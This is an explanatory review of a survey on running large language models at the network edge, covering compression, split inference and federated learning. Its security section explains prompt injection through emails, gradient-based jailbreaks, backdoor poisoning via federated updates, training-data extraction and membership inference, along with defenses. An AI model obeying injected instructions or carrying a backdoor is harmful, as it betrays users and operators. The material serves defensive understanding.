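# Friha, Ferrag and coauthors' survey of language models at the network edge: deployment, security and trustworthiness

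## What the survey is and what it means by edge intelligence

*LLM-Based Edge Intelligence*, by Friha, Ferrag and colleagues, is a 58-page survey published in the *IEEE Open Journal of the Communications Society* in 2024. It covers research on running large language models at the edge of communication networks, which means on phones, vehicles and sensors, or on servers close to them, instead of in distant data centers. Network engineers have spent years moving computation closer to users, but the best-known language models are far too big for most of the machines those engineers work with.

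A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts.

When someone types a question, the software splits it into tokens, converts each into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The last layer outputs a score for every token that could come next. The software uses a selection rule to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a set length. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the initial processing of the question "prefill" and the token-by-token part "decoding". To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, the software keeps intermediate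 results in a key-value cache, which grows with the text.

Parameters and cache both take up memory. Chen and colleagues calculate that a LLaMA model from Meta with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes for the parameters alone, because each one takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The first Gemini Nano models, which Google built for phones, have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters at four bits each, so the larger one fits in roughly 1.6 gigabytes, but it can do much less than the LLaMA model.

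### Device, edge and cloud

The network edge is the outer part of a network, where data enters it. It includes phones, cars, cameras, sensors, the gateways that connect them, and servers at places like base stations. Edge intelligence means running, and sometimes training, AI models there. Until recently these models were narrow. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)*, give object detection and traffic prediction as typical tasks, each with its own specialized model. LLM-based edge intelligence uses a language model instead, in the hope that one model can handle many tasks without being retrained for each.

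In their abstract, Friha and colleagues write of "intelligent edge devices" and "decentralized intelligence" without defining where the edge begins or ends. Other surveys do define it, but their definitions include different machines. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models*, place mobile edge intelligence between the device and the cloud, typically on a server at a base station. A broader usage, which fits the abstract better, also counts the device as part of the edge.

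Under either usage, edge intelligence differs from cloud AI, where the phone sends the question to a data center that runs the whole model. In purely on-device AI, one machine does everything and has no help when a request is too hard for it. Edge intelligence allows machines to cooperate. A phone might run a small model and pass difficult requests to a server a few kilometers away, or the phone and server might each run some layers of a single model. Apple's system, as Chen and colleagues describe it, runs models on the phone where possible and sends heavier requests to a private cloud, which makes it a device-and-cloud design.

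Another line of research, also often called edge intelligence, uses LLMs to manage the network itself, for example to decide how base stations should share radio spectrum. Qu and colleagues call this "LLMs for networks" and exclude it from their survey because it aims to improve the network, not to give the model somewhere to run. Such an LLM could run in a data center on another continent, whereas edge intelligence requires the computation to happen at the network edge, whatever the output is for.

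### Why anyone would move a model toward the user

Delay is the argument that comes up most. A car at 100 km/h travels about 2.8 meters in 100 milliseconds, and Qu and colleagues report that a round trip to the cloud often takes longer than that. For some autonomous driving tasks they cite a limit of 10 milliseconds, from the mobile-network standards body 3GPP. In that time the car moves 28 centimeters. They collect similar limits for three other applications:

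| Application | Delay limit | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile health | 400 ms | 10–50 Mbps |
| Humanoid robots | 10–100 ms | 80 Mbps–12 Gbps |
| Virtual assistants | 200 ms | 144 Mbps |
| Autonomous driving | 10 ms | 80 Mbps–12 Gbps |

Most of these are general engineering requirements, not measurements of language models. The 400 milliseconds is the delay people tolerate in a video call for a routine medical checkup, and the rate of up to 12 gigabits per second assumes a neural network split between a device and a server. The table is good evidence that the cloud is too slow for some jobs, but weaker evidence that an LLM at the edge would be fast enough, since the model still has to produce its answer one token at a time.

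Variable delay can be as troublesome as long delay. Chen and colleagues cite commuter routes and stadium events, where crowded mobile links make response times vary. A shorter network path avoids congestion further along, but interference and handovers between base stations still affect the radio link.

Processing data at the edge also reduces how much has to be sent over the network. An autonomous vehicle's cameras and laser scanners generate up to 4 terabytes a day, according to Qu and colleagues, and a fleet that uploaded all of it could overload the network. Text prompts are far smaller, so this argument applies mainly to models that take in images, video or other sensor data.

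Hospitals and banks also have a privacy reason to run language models at the edge. European data protection law treats health records as a special category, and sending clinical notes to an outside data center can put a hospital in breach. How much the edge helps depends on which device runs the model, since data sent to a telephone company's server has left the patient's phone, even if the server is nearby.

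Finally, a local model can keep working without a connection, such as in the rural areas, underground transit and disaster zones that Chen and colleagues mention. This is the hardest of the four reasons for a cloud provider to address, because a faster data center doesn't help a user who can't reach it. Working offline also requires the most from the local machine, which must hold a complete and useful model.

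### What the survey set out to do

The survey has six authors. The first is Othmane Friha, and the second, Mohamed Amine Ferrag, listed Guelma University in Algeria as his address on a 2025 paper. Burak Kantarci is at the University of Ottawa. The other three are Nassira Ghoualmi-Zine, Arda Ozgun and Burak Cakmak. Two of the six worked at the company Edge Signal, and the funders include a Canadian defence program. The article is on pages 5799 to 5856 of the journal's volume 5 and was registered on 9 September 2024. It cites 458 works in 58 pages, so most of them can get only a sentence or two.

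Friha and colleagues say in the abstract that researchers lacked a thorough account of LLM-based edge architectures that also covered security, optimization and responsible development. To fill this gap, they examine the architectures and design decisions, and compare techniques that make models more efficient and more autonomous on limited hardware. They then cover applications, the vulnerabilities of such systems and the defenses against them. The last part offers best practices and guiding principles for trustworthy deployment.

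Friha and coauthors' claim that earlier surveys left a gap is easiest to judge against the survey by Qu and colleagues, which came out about two months earlier. Qu and colleagues focus on resources, including how to store models on edge servers and deliver them to devices, how to train and run models at the edge, and how to save storage, computation and communication in future 6G mobile networks. They cover communication because they think earlier work on efficient LLMs neglected it, although it is a serious bottleneck in mobile networks. They list security as a direction for future research.

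Friha and colleagues list security, privacy, trustworthiness and responsible AI among their keywords, while Qu and colleagues list mobile edge computing, 6G and split learning. So there was room for both surveys, and the gap is real if it means that no single work had treated deployment and security together. Deciding which layers of a model to place on which base station is more central to Qu and colleagues' survey. Friha and colleagues' broader scope also leaves less space for each topic in their 58 pages.

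### Applications, and where one of the models really ran

The applications work that Friha and colleagues cite covers driving, healthcare, software engineering, robotics and finance, among other fields. The reasons for running models at the edge differ considerably between these fields. A robot that shares a room with people has to react quickly. A bank is probably most concerned about protecting its clients' transaction data, and a software company about keeping its code confidential. For both, a server in their own building might work as well as one at a base station.

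A study can involve an LLM and an edge device without running the LLM on the device. One example from the survey's reference list is *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, in which Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested Talk2Drive in a real car. A passenger says something like "I am running late", and speech recognition software turns the words into text. The LLM receives this text along with weather, traffic and map information and a record of the passenger's earlier commands and feedback. It then writes a short program that changes settings such as the target speed. The program is sent back to the car's control unit, which executes it unless the system finds that its format is invalid or that it contains dangerous values, such as a speed over the limit.

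The team described the LLM in this loop as "hosted on the cloud". In the paper's later version, *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023) identify it as GPT-4, accessed through the ChatGPT API. The car stored past commands and carried out the instructions, but no language model ran in or near it. In the later version, drivers took back control 75.9% less often with Talk2Drive. Because a cloud model was adjusting the car's settings, this result is not evidence that an LLM works at the edge.

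*LLM4AD* (2024), which includes experiments with Talk2Drive, reports a response time of 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 to 50 meters. The researchers consider this delay acceptable for a request to drive more conservatively but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking or collision avoidance.

The same experiments give a reason for caution about moving the model into the car. The network round trip took 200 to 400 milliseconds. If that counts once toward the total, subtracting the longest round trip from the shortest response still leaves 0.8 seconds, in which the car travels 22 meters. Most of the wait was therefore not due to the network, and presumably a large part of it was the model generating its answer. A car's computer is weaker than a data center, so it would need a much smaller model to respond faster.

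Safety researchers have since used Talk2Drive as a test case. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) ran its open-source code with several models and treated delay as a binding constraint, because a better answer is of little use if it arrives too late for the car to act safely. The paper aimed to show that dangerous failures exist in such a system even under ideal test conditions, not to estimate how often they would occur on the road.

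Talk2Drive might still count as edge intelligence under a looser definition. *Towards Edge General Intelligence via Large Language Models* (2024) divides such systems into centralized, hybrid and decentralized ones, and a cloud model that serves a car could be classed as centralized. But systems that met this definition would not necessarily have any of the benefits that motivate the field. Talk2Drive sends the passenger's words to an outside company and cannot interpret a command without a connection.

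### How later papers describe the survey

By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 114 citations of the survey, or about six a month since it appeared. That is a healthy number for a survey, though a citation can mean very little. *Cognitive Edge Computing* (2025), another broad survey of the field, for example, lists it among many other references.

Some closely related surveys leave Friha and colleagues' survey out of their comparisons with earlier work. Luo and colleagues list eight earlier works on LLMs at the edge in a table. One of the descriptions fits Qu and colleagues' survey, but none clearly fits Friha and colleagues'. In their own comparison, Chen and colleagues also name Qu and colleagues but not Friha and colleagues. They complain that existing surveys of edge inference stay at a high level and lack detail on the problems specific to LLMs.

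*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), gives the most favorable description of the survey, calling it "thorough and forward-looking" and a "valuable reference". That paper reviews attacks on AI agents, which are LLM systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf. Its first author, Mohamed Amine Ferrag, also co-wrote the survey it praises, so this is not an independent judgment.

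Ferrag and colleagues also list as a limitation that the survey leaves out coordination among multiple agents and the risks in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. Their new paper is about these topics, and they fault most of the other surveys in the same table on similar grounds. The survey could not have covered all of these protocols, because Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, the first one Ferrag and colleagues discuss, in November 2024, two months after the survey came out.

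## How a large model is made to run on small machines

A language model can run on a phone only if its parameters fit in memory, and it can answer at a useful speed only if the phone reads that memory fast enough. Both limits are tight for a model like Meta's Llama-2-7B, from 2023, which has 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer.

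The parameters (also called weights) take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, or 3.5 GB at 4 bits. The key-value cache takes up additional memory. For every token in the conversation, each of the 32 layers stores two lists of 4,096 numbers, which adds about 0.5 MB to the cache at 16 bits. A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore needs about 2 GB. Many newer models store less because parts of each layer share the same keys and values. Llama 3 8B's cache, for example, is a quarter of this size.

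Speed is limited because the processor has to read every weight to generate each token. If the memory delivers 50 GB per second, reading 3.5 GB of 4-bit weights takes 0.07 seconds, which caps the speed near 14 tokens a second. At 16 bits the cap is below 4. A full cache adds 2 GB to each pass and lowers the 4-bit cap to about 9. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) describes work on a slower device, the small KV260 board, whose memory delivers 19.2 GB per second. At that rate the 4-bit model could not exceed 5.5 tokens a second.

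Measurements fit this calculation well. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) timed a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at 16 bits on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that reads about 1,000 GB per second. The calculation predicts at least 14 milliseconds per token, and the card took 310 milliseconds for 20 tokens, or 15.5 each. The card can perform 165 operations for every byte it reads, but generating text requires only about one operation per byte. A smaller model would therefore speed up generation by reducing the bytes read per token, while a faster processor would barely help.

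### Fewer bits per weight

Friha and colleagues cite work on three ways to shrink a model: quantization, pruning and distillation. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The simplest version rounds every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, Δ is the spacing of the grid, and max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group of weights that shares the grid. Suppose a group contains −0.80, 0.34, 0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. The software stores the integers −8, 3, 1 and 0, and later converts them to −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. If the group also contained a weight of −8.0, the spacing would be 1.0, and 0.34, 0.12 and 0.04 would all become zero. To limit this error, software commonly uses groups of 128 weights. Storing a 16-bit Δ for each group adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

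Plain rounding handles each weight separately, although the goal is to preserve the output of the whole layer. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) runs about 260,000 tokens of web text through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It then rounds the weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error in the layer's output.

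In the example above, suppose the inputs to the second and third weights are always equal, so only the sum of these weights, 0.46, affects the output. Plain rounding gives 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. GPTQ rounds 0.34 to 0.30, adds the missing 0.04 to the next weight and rounds the resulting 0.16 to 0.20. The sum is now 0.50, so the error falls from 0.06 to 0.04. Real inputs are only partly correlated, and GPTQ uses the matrix H = 2XXᵀ to calculate how large each correction should be.

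Frantar and colleagues measured the loss of quality as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. For OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, perplexity rose from 8.34 to 8.37 with GPTQ at 4 bits and to 10.54 with plain rounding. Quantizing the model with GPTQ took about four hours on one A100. Perplexity rose more for the 1.3-billion-parameter version, from 14.63 to 15.47 with GPTQ. Frantar and colleagues welcomed the finding that larger models are generally easier to quantize, because those need compression most. But phones can only hold the smaller models, which are generally harder to quantize.

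AWQ protects the weights that matter most. Lin and colleagues found that these are the weights that multiply large inputs, whatever their own size. When they rounded a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits lowered perplexity to 11.4 when they chose those weights by input size, but only to 22.4 when they chose the largest weights.

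Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.34 becomes 0.68 and rounds to 0.70, which has the effect of 0.35 because the input is halved. The error drops from 0.04 to 0.01. Too large a factor would raise the group's maximum and make the grid coarser for the other weights, so AWQ searches for a compromise in each layer.

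Lin and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits:

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 5.73 | 6.66 |
| GPTQ | 5.69 | 6.43 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 6.24 |

At 4 bits the differences are small, and even plain rounding does fairly well. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of how well a model does useful work. On a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model solved 38.5% at 16 bits, 37.5% after plain rounding, 32.0% after GPTQ and 40.6% after AWQ. Compression is unlikely to have made the model better at programming, so a gap of two points probably means little. GPTQ's drop is larger. Lin and colleagues suspect that GPTQ can fit its sample text too closely, though it competes with their own method, AWQ.

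GPTQ and AWQ compress a model after it has been trained. Quantization-aware training instead simulates rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that tolerate it. In 2023, Lin and colleagues thought this required too much computation for LLMs. Google now does it for its small open models, as Lacombe and Sanseviero announced in *Gemma 4 QAT models* (2026).

### Fewer weights, or a smaller model

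Pruning removes weights altogether. Chen and colleagues describe SparseGPT, which removed more than half of the weights of OPT and LLaMA models without retraining, and Wanda, which removes small weights that also have small inputs. Both leave zeros scattered through the model, and the software has to use some of the saved space to record where they are. In a 4-bit model, removing half the weights lowers the average to 2 bits per position, but one marker bit per position raises it to 3, so the saving is a quarter. Ordinary processors also need special support to skip scattered zeros quickly.

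Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers. Removing 8 of the example model's 32 layers cuts about a quarter of the weights and a quarter of the cache, and the remaining model runs on any chip. This does more damage to the model, so developers usually retrain it afterwards. Chen and colleagues report that one such model, Sheared-LLaMA, needed about 3% of the computation of training from scratch.

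In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". If they can see the teacher's internals, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. After "The patient has a", the teacher might assign "fever" 50%, "cough" 30% and "piano" almost nothing. These probabilities carry more information than the single word that came next in the training text. Training adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

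If a company sells access to its model but keeps the weights secret, developers can still train a smaller "student" model on its answers. Chen and colleagues cite work in which students with as few as 0.3 billion parameters learned step-by-step reasoning from models with more than 100 billion. They also warn that students may do poorly on complex reasoning. Since the student is an ordinary model, its developers can quantize it too.

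### On one machine or split between two

The simplest option is to run the whole compressed model on the user's device. An edge server has more memory and can serve many users at once. With the example model loaded at 16 bits, an 80 GB A100 has 66 GB left, enough to cache about 30 conversations of 4,096 tokens. At each step, it reads the weights once to generate a token for every conversation, so serving 30 people takes much less than 30 times as long as serving one.

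In split inference, two machines each hold part of the model. Suppose a phone has the first 8 layers and a nearby server has the other 24. The phone converts the latest token into 4,096 numbers, runs them through its layers and adds the new keys and values to its own part of the cache. It then sends the resulting 4,096 numbers, about 8 KB at 16 bits each, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers with its own cache, selects the next token and sends back that token's number in the vocabulary, which takes only a few bytes. The phone then repeats the process with the new token.

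At 14 tokens a second, the phone uploads about 0.9 megabits per second, which most mobile connections can handle. The prompt is a bigger problem because 1,000 tokens produce 8.2 MB of intermediate numbers. Uploading them takes 1.3 seconds at 50 megabits per second, the 5G upload speed that *Towards Edge General Intelligence via Large Language Models* assumes. The same prompt as plain English text is only about 4 KB, so split inference sends roughly 2,000 times as much data as sending the text would.

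A server that can run 24 layers can usually run all 32, so the main benefit of splitting a model of this size is that the phone doesn't send the text itself. However, attackers can sometimes recover the text from the intermediate numbers, and the server in this example still has access to the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that keeps both the first and last layers on the device. The server then has to send back 8 KB for each token, but it handles neither the question nor the answer as text. Splitting may be the only way to run a model that is too large for any one machine.

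Each generated token also needs a round trip. At 20 milliseconds per trip, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds longer, and the phone can't send tokens ahead of time because each depends on the one before. Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips. A small model on the phone drafts several tokens, and a large model on the server checks them in one pass. If the large model accepts the first three of four and replaces the fourth, one round trip produces four tokens. The answer is as good as the large model's own, but the time saved depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts.

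### Centralized, hybrid and decentralized systems

*Towards Edge General Intelligence via Large Language Models* sorts systems by where their language models run. In a centralized system, one LLM on a central server uses the edge devices as data sources and tools. SMART-LLM, for example, turns a general instruction into a plan for several robots. A centralized system is the cheapest to build because the devices need no AI hardware, but it stops working if the server fails. It can also overload the network when thousands of cameras send video at once.

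A hybrid system puts small models on the devices and keeps a large one at the center. A program called a router estimates how hard each request is and chooses which model answers it. Chen and colleagues report that one router reduced calls to the large model by up to 40% without lowering response quality. However, the operator has to maintain both sets of models, and users get a poor answer when the router underestimates how hard a request is.

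In a decentralized system, each device runs its own small model and communicates directly with the others. The system can keep working when a central server is unreachable, but coordinating the devices takes time and bandwidth, and it is hard to make all of them follow the same policy.

Some of the paper's decentralized examples use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI runs in data centers. These systems distribute decisions among several agents, but the computation still happens in the cloud, as it did with Talk2Drive.

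### Adapting a model to local data

A hospital or factory may want a model adapted to its own vocabulary and procedures. Retraining all 7 billion weights takes several times the 14 GB of memory needed to store them, because the training software keeps additional numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

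For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is typically 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. If a developer adapts two matrices in each of the 32 layers, this adds 4.2 million numbers, or 8.4 MB. The device still has to hold the original weights during training, but it can keep them at 4 bits.

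Federated learning lets many devices train a model together without pooling their data. A coordinator sends the current model to a group of devices. Each one trains it for a short time on its own data and returns only the changes. The coordinator averages these, usually giving more influence to devices with more data, and starts the next round with the updated model. For example, if training on 100 examples raises a weight by 0.02 on one phone, and training on 300 examples raises it by 0.06 on another, the coordinator raises it by 0.05.

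If each phone uploaded all the weights at 16 bits, it would send 14 GB per round, which takes about three hours at 10 megabits per second. With LoRA, it sends 8.4 MB in about seven seconds. But averaging the A and B matrices separately does not give the average of their products, so the coordinator's update is only approximate. Chen and colleagues also note that devices with unreliable connections hold up the others or send outdated changes. The raw data stays on the device, but the uploaded changes can reveal some of it.

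### What "autonomy techniques" probably means

Friha and colleagues use the phrase "autonomy techniques" in their abstract without explaining it. Their references on LLM agents suggest that it means letting a model plan, use tools and respond to the results without a person directing each step. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use "autonomy" in a similar sense in *Toward Edge General Intelligence With Agentic AI and Agentification*, where they criticize traditional edge intelligence for its static models and "limited cognitive autonomy".

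Agents put more strain on small machines than ordinary questions do. If an agent takes ten steps and writes 300 tokens in each, the example model needs at least three and a half minutes at 14 tokens a second, and its cache grows by 1.5 GB. Chen and colleagues suggest running a small agent on the device for private steps and larger ones on edge servers or in the cloud for harder reasoning.

### What phones and edge servers run now

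Google offers its current family of open models, Gemma 4, in sizes suited to different machines. *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the E2B and E4B models for phones, a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory, and models with 26 and 31 billion parameters for machines with dedicated graphics processors. The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It still needs memory for all of them, but it generates text faster than a model of the same size that reads every weight for each token.

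In July 2026 Google released a version of E2B for the AI processor in its Pixel 10 phones. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the model can plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart-home devices offline. *Lokales KI-Modell* (Stegmüller) gives the download size as 3.11 GB, about twice that of the larger of the first Gemini Nano models. For other Android phones, *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026) gives a size of about 2.6 GB and recommends at least 6 GB of memory. Mayol, an app developer, trained a Gemma model to identify the food in a photo of a plate and ran it on a Pixel 8 Pro.

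Much larger models now fit on phones if each weight is stored in few enough bits. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a version of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 in which every weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale shared by a group of weights. This takes 1.125 bits per weight and cuts the model from 54 GB to 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro. That is slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter example at 4 bits, so at 50 GB per second the speed limit is similar, at about 13 tokens a second. PrismML's 5.9 GB version for laptops also allows weights of zero and gives better quality.

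Published research contains less information about what edge servers run in practice. Chen and colleagues list models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as typical for testing edge inference. Many date from 2024 or earlier, including Gemma 2, Phi-3 and the OPT models that Frantar and colleagues used to test GPTQ. Tests on these older models probably understate what an edge server can do today. At 4 bits, the largest Gemma 4 model takes up about 16 GB, so a single 24 GB graphics card could hold it with room for the cache.

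## Security and privacy risks, and the defenses against them

A language model on a phone faces most of the attacks that a model in a data center faces, plus a few that are possible only because all or part of the model is outside the data center. Friha and colleagues say in their abstract that they cover defenses for "the integrity and confidentiality of data processed at the edge", but many of the attacks in the works they cite have little to do with the edge. For each attack, it is useful to know whether moving the model creates the risk, worsens it or leaves it unchanged.

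| Attack | What the attacker gets | What the attacker needs | Effect of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Influence over what the model does | A way to place text where the model will read it | Little change |
| Training-data extraction | Passages from the training text | Many queries | Little change |
| Jailbreak | An answer the model should refuse | Access to the model | Worse |
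| Poisoning and backdoors | A model that misbehaves, sometimes only on a trigger | Influence over training data, updates or the model file | Worse |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | The record and the model's token probabilities | Worse |
| Reading model updates | Text that a device trained on | The updates it sends | New |
| Reading split-inference traffic | The user's text | The intermediate numbers | New |
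| Copying the model from a device | The weights | Physical or privileged access | New |

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *LLM Security*, sort attacks by whether they happen during or after training. An attacker can target training on a phone only if the phone adapts a downloaded model to its owner's data, rather than just running it.

### Attacks that work the same way anywhere

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read as part of its task, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow a sentence in the email that looks like a command. This is equally true on a phone and in a data center. An offline model can't send anything to the attacker immediately, but it could still delete a file or change a calendar entry.

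Input filters scan incoming text for suspicious instructions. Attackers can evade them by rewording their text, and a filter strict enough to catch most rewordings will also block harmless emails that ask the reader to do something. If the filter is a language model, it also uses phone memory that the main model needs.

Another approach is to separate instructions from data. StruQ, a 2024 design from the University of California, Berkeley, puts the user's instruction and the outside text in separate sections with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the outside text. The researchers also trained the model on examples where the data section contains commands and the correct answer ignores them. Because the model learns this only from examples, there is no guarantee that it will always ignore such commands. StruQ did well against handwritten injections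 but less well against text that a program had optimized using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Anyone with the weights can compute gradients, so deploying a model at the edge does make this attack somewhat easier.

Models also memorize some of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much of it an outsider could recover. They first tested nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose 50 because chance overlaps between new news articles and an older dataset had never exceeded 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of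 the output was memorized text. The matches included between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences per model, and larger models generally leaked more.

Nasr and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with $200 in queries. The model had seemed to leak almost no training data at first, but they suspected that its chat training was hiding memorized text, and they found a type of prompt that made it produce ordinary web text instead of chat responses. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they identified memorized text by comparing the output with nine terabytes of public text. They estimated that more queries could yield over ten times as many examples. The attack didn't work on the other production models they tested.

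Chat training has since proved unreliable at preventing the extraction of training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo this training and that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

Moving the model to a phone may even reduce leaks of text that the developer collected, because phones hold smaller models. But someone with the weights can query the model without limit, and no provider will notice and cut them off.

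The usual defense is to remove duplicates from the training data, since models are more likely to memorize text they see repeatedly. In the 2023 measurements, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model leaked slightly more with deduplication (837,582 different sequences) than without it (811,384), and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that Pythia's developers trained the models with and without deduplication on the same total amount of text, so the deduplicated models went over their smaller dataset about one and a half times.

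### Attacks that the edge makes easier

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Against a cloud model, attackers can only send text, and the provider can watch for attempts and close accounts. Attackers who have the weights can test inputs in private, compute gradients, or retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. If the weights are openly published, they can do all this without access to anyone's phone. Edge deployment also puts identical copies of a model on many devices, so an input that works on one car's model will probably work on every car of that type. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that attackers can also develop an input on the full-precision model and then use it against the quantized one.

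Developers can add known attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, object that this adversarial training may need too much computation for a mobile device, but that matters less if the developer trains the model in a data center before release. Attackers also keep inventing inputs that don't resemble the training examples, which is a bigger limitation.

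Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. To poison a cloud model, an attacker has to get text into the developer's training data. In federated learning, any participating device can attack the model more directly, through the updates it sends. The coordinator can't see the data behind an update, so it is hard to tell an attacker from an honest device with unusual data (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026, *Trustworthy Edge AI*).

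The coordinator can reduce the damage by using a median instead of an average. If three phones send changes of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 for a weight and an attacker sends 10, the average is 2.53 but the median is 0.05. But the median also discards what honest but unusual devices have learned, and it won't stop an attacker who controls more than half of the devices.

An attacker can also tamper with a model file after training. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2021 attack called DeepPayload, which added hidden functions to the models inside apps and affected 54 of the 116 apps tested. Cryptographic signatures can reveal such a change if the app checks them and the attacker can't remove the check.

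Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. The attacker computes how surprising the record is to the model:

L(x) = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})]

Here x₁ to x_T are the record's tokens. If L(x) is below some threshold, the attacker guesses that the model trained on the record. For a 20-token note, L(x) is 32.2 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.2, and 13.9 if the model has trained on the note and gives each token 0.5. Stock phrases also have a low L(x) under models that never trained on them, so a careful attacker compares L(x) with its value under the original model.

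This comparison is easy when the device uses a public model with a private adaptation, because the attacker can download the model as it was before adaptation. Huang and colleagues add that local datasets are small and specialized, so the model tends to fit individual records closely. A single record usually has much less effect on a general-purpose model, which is trained on far more data.

Differential privacy limits that trace mathematically. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S,

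P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε at 0.1 and a negligible δ, including one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With ε at 8, the limit is a factor of almost 3,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence on the gradient and adding random noise. Averaging over many examples reduces the effect of the noise, so a model trained on a phone's 100 messages loses more quality for the same protection than one trained on a hospital's 100,000 notes. Xu and colleagues warn that even a small loss of accuracy in a medical app could delay treatment or cause a misdiagnosis.

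### Exposures that come with the edge

An update in federated learning can reveal the data behind it. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix. For a single example, each row of the gradient for that matrix is the input multiplied by one output's error signal. If the input is (2, 0, 1) and the error signals for two outputs are 0.5 and −0.1, the rows are (1, 0, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0, −0.1). Anyone who sees the gradient therefore knows the input except for its scale.

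Real updates mix many tokens and several training steps. To recover the training text, an attacker can start with invented text, compute the update it would produce and adjust the text until that update matches the real one. Huang and colleagues argue that this works faster against LoRA because its updates are so small. Size alone doesn't establish this, because a smaller update also gives the attacker fewer numbers to match, so more texts might fit it.

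Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator. Two phones with updates of 0.02 and 0.06 can agree on a random number, say 5. One adds it and sends 5.02, the other subtracts it and sends −4.94, and the coordinator still gets the correct total of 0.08. But Sen and Dasgupta point out that a coordinator that can't see individual updates can't check them for poisoning. For example, it can't take a simple median of them.

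In the earlier example of split inference, the phone runs 8 of Llama-2-7B's layers and then sends the server 4,096 numbers for each token. If the split came before the first layer, these numbers would be a row from a table with one row for each of the model's 32,000 tokens, and anyone with the table could look up the token. After 8 layers, the numbers also depend on the preceding text, but much of the original row remains because each layer adds its result to the numbers instead of replacing them. The phone sends 65,536 bits for each token, far more than the 15 bits needed to identify one token out of 32,000.

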